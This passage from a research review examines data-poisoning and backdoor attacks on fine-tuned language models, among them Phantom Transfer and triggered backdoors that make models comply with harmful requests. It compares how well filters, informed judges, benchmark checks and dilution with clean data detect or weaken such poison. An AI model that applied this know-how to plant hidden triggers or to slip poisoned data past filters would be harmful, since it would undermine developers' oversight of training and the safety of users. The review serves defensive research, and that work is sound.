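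These results would not be a fair test of the original methods even at a low poisoning rate. All but Isolation Forest normally use representations from a network trained on the suspect data, but these tests used representations from a general-purpose model that converts sentences into lists of numbers and had not learned the poison.

#### Comparing the data with an outside reference

A reference from outside the dataset can provide the contrast between clean and poisoned data that the dataset lacks. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and of data poisoned for each of the four targets. It identified which of these five kinds an example belonged to about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then removed every example that it did not classify as clean.

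This stopped the Stalin attack completely in GPT-4.1 mini. The other three attacks still succeeded 34% of the time for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom. The classifier also recognised the Stalin examples best, so the outcome depended on how easily it could tell poisoned data from clean data. A real developer would have no labelled examples of the exact attack.

A classifier that makes too many mistakes to clean a dataset might still show that the dataset is poisoned. Suppose it labels 50% of clean examples "clean", but only 30% of poisoned ones. In a sample of 1,000, it would label about 500 as clean if the dataset were clean and about 300 if it were fully poisoned. Chance would typically move either figure by only about 15, so the developer could easily tell the two datasets apart. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on the whole dataset with records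 of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

A low benchmark score may also be a sign of poisoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on clean data from Gemma 3, but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned versions. The gap was smaller with data from GPT-4.1, where the model scored 70% after training on clean data and 56% to 63% after training on poisoned data. A developer could recognise a low score as suspicious only by comparing it with the score of a model trained on similar clean data.

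### Half-poisoned data that a judge could clean completely

Some heavily poisoned datasets may still be possible to clean, even though these filters failed. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks in which harmless-looking answers to multiple-choice questions carry a hidden code. Half of each dataset was poisoned, with 1,035 encoded examples and 1,035 ordinary ones.

When given a description of each attack and the codebook, and asked to remove the encoded examples, GPT-5 removed all of them and kept every ordinary one. This tested only the filtering, and no model was trained on the remaining data.

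A judge that compares each example with a known description of the poison doesn't need most of the data to be clean. If its error rates stayed the same, it would recognise the encoded examples just as well whether they made up 5% or 95% of the data. But it does need that description, and few developers would have an attacker's codebook.

Phantom Transfer reports the opposite result at the same poisoning rate. In a version with a trigger, Draganov and colleagues mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. The trained models favoured Catholicism more strongly when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Unlike the encoded examples, these poisoned examples could not be recognised individually.

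| Data | Poisoning rate | Result of filtering with an informed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that carry a known code | 50% | Removes all of the poison and no clean examples |
| Phantom Transfer with a trigger | 50% | The attack still works |
| Phantom Transfer without a trigger | 100% | Flags at most 5.8%; the attack still works |

Individual Phantom Transfer examples would be no easier to recognise at a lower poisoning rate. If they made up only 5% of a dataset, a judge with 5.8% recall would still miss about 94% of them. But such a small share might not affect the trained model much.

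### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Souly and colleagues found that the harm from any remaining poisoned examples depends much more on their number than on their share of the data. Besides their pretraining experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger and to refuse other harmful requests. They mixed varying numbers of poisoned examples with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones.

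For a given number of poisoned examples, this hundredfold increase in harmless data hardly changed the attack success rate. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and each reported point was the median of five runs.

Draganov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Phantom Transfer. When they trained Gemma 3 to favour Catholicism using data that was 40% poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. This evidence covers one model, one target and a much narrower range of dataset sizes than the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

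#### Why the two results may both be right

The most important difference is probably whether the attack uses a trigger. Suppose a model has a single setting for how warmly it speaks about a religion, and an attack without a trigger tries to raise it. Poisoned examples pull the setting towards 10, clean examples pull it towards 0, and training settles on the average. If 40% of the examples are poisoned, the setting ends up at 4, whether the dataset has 5,000 examples or 10,000. Adding clean data would weaken this attack because it would lower the average.

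When the poisoned examples contain a trigger, the model can learn one behaviour for prompts with the trigger and another for all other prompts. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they have little influence on the first behaviour. Every example that does contain it is poisoned, even if such examples make up only 1% of the dataset. The attack needs enough of them for the model to learn the trigger, and adding clean data does little to prevent this.

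The design of the fine-tuning experiment also matters. Because Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a refusal, only the amount of harmless data varied independently. Three datasets with 500 poisoned examples would look like this:

| Harmless examples | Harmful requests with refusals | Triggered requests with compliant answers | Poisoned share of all data | Poisoned share of harmful requests |
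|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 25% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 4.5% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.5% | 50% |

The experiment therefore shows that harmless data does not weaken the backdoor. It does not show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals, or clean examples in which the trigger appears and the model still refuses. It also does not show how a different mixture of harmful and harmless data would affect an attack without a trigger.

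Triggers do not explain all of the results. In the supervised fine-tuning attack by Das and colleagues, the subject of the prompt acts as a trigger, so clean examples about other subjects should have had little influence. Yet the attack had almost no effect when half of the data was clean.

Das and colleagues also say that their attacks generally grew stronger at higher poisoning rates, in contrast to the earlier finding that success levels off. CBA did grow stronger, but VPI was no stronger at 100% than at 5%. They report results only by poisoning rate, so their experiments don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data.

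#### Many poisoned examples in one batch

The required number of poisoned examples varies more when they are densely packed. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter language model switch from English to German. When 0.1% to 5% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Souly and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch from 10% to 50%. When the share was higher, the model had to see more poisoned examples before the attack worked. They suggest that the attack needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, as well as enough of those examples in total. With batches of 1,024, a thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten updates at a 10% share, but only about two at 50%.

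An attack that succeeds when its poisoned examples are spread thinly could fail with the same number of examples if they fill most of a short training run. Souly and colleagues treat this effect as secondary because they expect realistic attacks to involve few poisoned examples per batch, but it may matter for heavily poisoned fine-tuning data.

#### What each result means for filtering

Suppose a developer has 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 2,000 are poisoned. The best response depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset.

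| What the developer does | Poisoned examples left | Poisoned share | Effect if the number matters | Effect if the share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete half of the data at random | 1,000 | 40% | Helps only if 1,000 are too few | None |
| Add 15,000 trusted examples | 2,000 | 10% | None | Weakens the attack |
| Remove 83% of the poison and no clean examples | 340 | 10% | Helps only if 340 are too few | Weakens the attack |
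| Remove 83% of the poison and half of the clean examples | 340 | 18% | Helps only if 340 are too few | Weakens the attack less |

If the number of poisoned examples matters, the filter needs very high recall, as it does against image backdoors. False positives do not help the attacker, so the developer can discard suspicious examples freely as long as enough clean data remains for training.

If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a filter with moderate recall can help, but every clean example it removes raises that share. A filter that removes the same proportion of poisoned and clean examples achieves nothing, because the share stays the same. The informed judge's results against Phantom Transfer are close to this case.

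Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In the German-language experiment, the attack success rate slowly fell as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Three models that had all reached almost 100% attack success lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been distributed across batches. In a separate test, backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive later training to follow instructions. Other researchers have found backdoors that survive such training, particularly in larger models.

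Draganov and colleagues note that mixing in clean data can also weaken their attack, but only if the developer has enough trustworthy data. Diluting a fully poisoned dataset of 52,000 examples to a poisoned share of 10% would take 468,000 clean examples. A developer with that much trustworthy data could train on it alone.
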